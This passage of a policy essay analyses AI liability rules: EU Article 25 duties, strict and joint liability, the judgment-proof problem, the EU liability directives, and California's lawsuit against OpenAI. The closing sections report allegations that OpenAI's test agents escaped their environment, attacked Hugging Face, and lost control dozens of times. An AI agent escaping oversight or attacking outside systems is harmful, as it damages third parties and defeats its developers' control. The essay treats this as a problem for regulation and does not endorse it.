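A provider's usage terms can remove its duty to share information and access. Under Article 25, an employer that turns a general-purpose AI system into a hiring tool can normally ask the original provider for documentation, information about known failures and access for testing. The provider doesn't have to supply any of this if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. It could put that prohibition in its standard terms and still collect fees from employers who ignored it.

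Schnurr would also let suppliers rule out high-risk uses in their agreements with vendors. But a supplier with a direct contract for the hiring tool would keep its duties if it had advertised its model for recruitment, or had known about that use and accepted it. This exception is sensible, and the EU should consider extending it to providers whose systems employers adapt themselves.

Article 25 allows the AI Office to publish model contract terms, but they are voluntary, so a small vendor couldn't make a large developer accept them. Under the EU's Data Act, by contrast, an unfair term that one business imposes on another in a contract about data isn't binding. A similar rule for AI could stop developers from capping their liability for losses they cause by breaching their own legal duties. It should leave firms free to bargain over other risks, since the vendor may be able to handle some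 of them more cheaply than the developer.

### Who should pay after something goes wrong

Liability is a backstop when these duties fail to prevent harm. Under fault-based liability, the victim normally has to prove that a firm failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. Under strict liability, the firm has to pay even if it was careful, though the victim must still prove what caused the harm.

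Strict liability can encourage precautions that a court would not notice. Suppose the vendor knows that cleaning its training data would cost $20,000 and prevent $50,000 of expected harm. If courts consider only whether it ran the standard bias tests, fault-based liability gives it no reason to clean the data. Under strict liability, it would have to pay for the harm, so cleaning the data would save it $30,000. Victims also need less evidence about the vendor's internal decisions under strict liability.

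The main objection is that firms may have to pay for harm they couldn't reasonably prevent. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) call strict liability for whoever deploys an AI agent an open legal question. They warn that strict liability would discourage firms from using agents if they had no practical way to manage or insure the risk. The objection applies more strongly to a small employer using someone else's agent than to the company that designed it.

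When several firms are responsible for the same harm, the law also has to decide how much each must pay. Suppose the applicant has a valid claim for $100,000. The developer is 50% responsible, the vendor 30% and the employer 20%, but the vendor is bankrupt. If each firm owes only its own share, she gets $70,000. Under joint and several liability, she can collect the full $100,000 from either the developer or the employer, which can then ask the other to contribute.

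Joint and several liability protects a claimant if the vendor goes bankrupt and spares her from working out each firm's share. But if the developer is abroad and refuses to pay, an employer that was 20% responsible could have to pay everything. Colorado's new law, by contrast, allocates fault in discrimination claims according to each firm's relative responsibility.

Applicants may also be able to sue the vendor under existing discrimination law. Blycha and colleagues note that in *Mobley v. Workday*, a US court in 2024 allowed a claim to proceed that Workday, the vendor of an AI screening tool, had acted as the employer's agent. The court did not decide whether Workday had discriminated.

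### When a firm can't afford the damage

A firm that can't pay for the harm it causes has too little reason to prevent it. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). "Judgment proof" is the legal term for someone too poor to pay what a court orders.

Suppose a firm has assets of $1 million and a 1% chance each year of causing a $50 million loss. A $100,000 precaution would reduce the chance to 0.1%.

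| | Without the precaution | With the precaution | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss to society | $500,000 | $50,000 | $450,000 |
| Expected liability of the firm | $10,000 | $1,000 | $9,000 |

The precaution would bring society a net gain of $350,000, but the firm would lose $91,000 by taking it. Under strict liability, the firm would need assets of about $11.1 million for the precaution to be worthwhile. Under fault-based liability, it would need about $10 million, because taking the precaution would free it from liability completely. Raising the damages from $50 million to $500 million would not change the firm's decision, since it can lose only what it has.

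Compulsory insurance can help. An insurer that covered the full loss would have to charge at least $500,000 a year without the precaution and $50,000 with it, leaving aside the insurer's costs and profit. The firm would then save money by spending $100,000 on safety. But the insurer would have to check that the firm had taken the precaution, so it would need much of the same evidence as a regulator. Without that evidence, it might charge every firm the same premium or refuse to cover any of them.

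Joint and several liability can also help if a richer firm shares responsibility with a poorer one and can influence it. A developer that might have to pay for a small vendor's mistakes would have a reason to check the vendor's testing, although it might instead decide to supply only large vendors.

In Case B, a cyberattack on a country's power grid could do more damage than any AI company, even the developer, could pay for. This limit would also weaken the liability clause in the draft SAFE AI Act. Insurers may be unable to cover such a loss either. The risk of uncompensated damage is another reason to require the developer to test and secure the model in advance.

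### Europe's two liability directives

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to bring it into national law. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and expressly includes software, whether the customer downloads it or uses it through the cloud. The manufacturer of a defective component can be liable alongside the manufacturer of the finished product. A firm that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control can become liable as its manufacturer.

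If a hospital's diagnostic tool missed a tumour because of a defect in the underlying model, an injured patient could therefore have a claim against both the tool's maker and the model's developer. The two would be jointly and severally liable. They couldn't exclude their liability to the patient by contract, but they could agree on how to divide the cost between themselves. Courts must also consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety.

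Under the directive, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protections for trade secrets, once the patient has presented a plausible case. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. Courts can also presume a defect or its causal link to the injury when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient has shown that the defect or link is likely. A developer would therefore gain much less by keeping poor records or refusing to share them.

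None of this would help the rejected applicant, because the directive does not cover discrimination or a lost job opportunity by itself. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to certain property and the loss of personal data files. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, although a company that builds such software into its own product can be liable for the result.

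A separate proposal from 2022, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped her more. It covered fault-based claims and would have let courts order firms to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If she proved that a firm had breached a relevant duty, a court could in some cases have presumed that the breach caused the AI's output. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposal, and later did.

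Incidents involving AI agents have revived the debate. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute names Kim van Sparrentak, Brando Benifei and Axel Voss among members of the European Parliament who have pointed to gaps in the law. One concern is harm from companies' experiments. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, maintains that the AI Act is enough to deal with the risks from autonomous agents.

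The critics are right that the Product Liability Directive leaves a gap here. It covers only products on the market or in service and compensates only individuals, so a company like Hugging Face could not use it to recover losses from an attack by a model still being tested. The company might have a claim under national law, but the rules and the evidence required could differ between member states.

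### California's case against OpenAI

California is testing how it can use older laws to respond to such an attack. On 16 November 2026 its Attorney General, Rob Bonta, filed *People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation* in San Francisco Superior Court. The suit also names OpenAI Group PBC. It relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on its public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights shared by a community.

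The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, while assuring the public that it had strict controls. The complaint calls the July attack on Hugging Face entirely foreseeable. It alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

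About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to the filing as described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. The case is at an early stage, and the court has not decided whether the allegations are true.

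The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return improperly obtained money and give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would total only $400,000. They could be far larger if the court counted every customer OpenAI had misled. For a company of OpenAI's size, an order to change how it tests models could matter more than the penalties.

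The dispute also shows how hard it can be to get evidence after an incident. Bonta's office served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September, but the complaint alleges that the company responded mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If so, even a state with investigative powers struggled to learn what happened. A duty to record and promptly report every escape from a test environment would give a regulator the basic facts before it had to sue for them.
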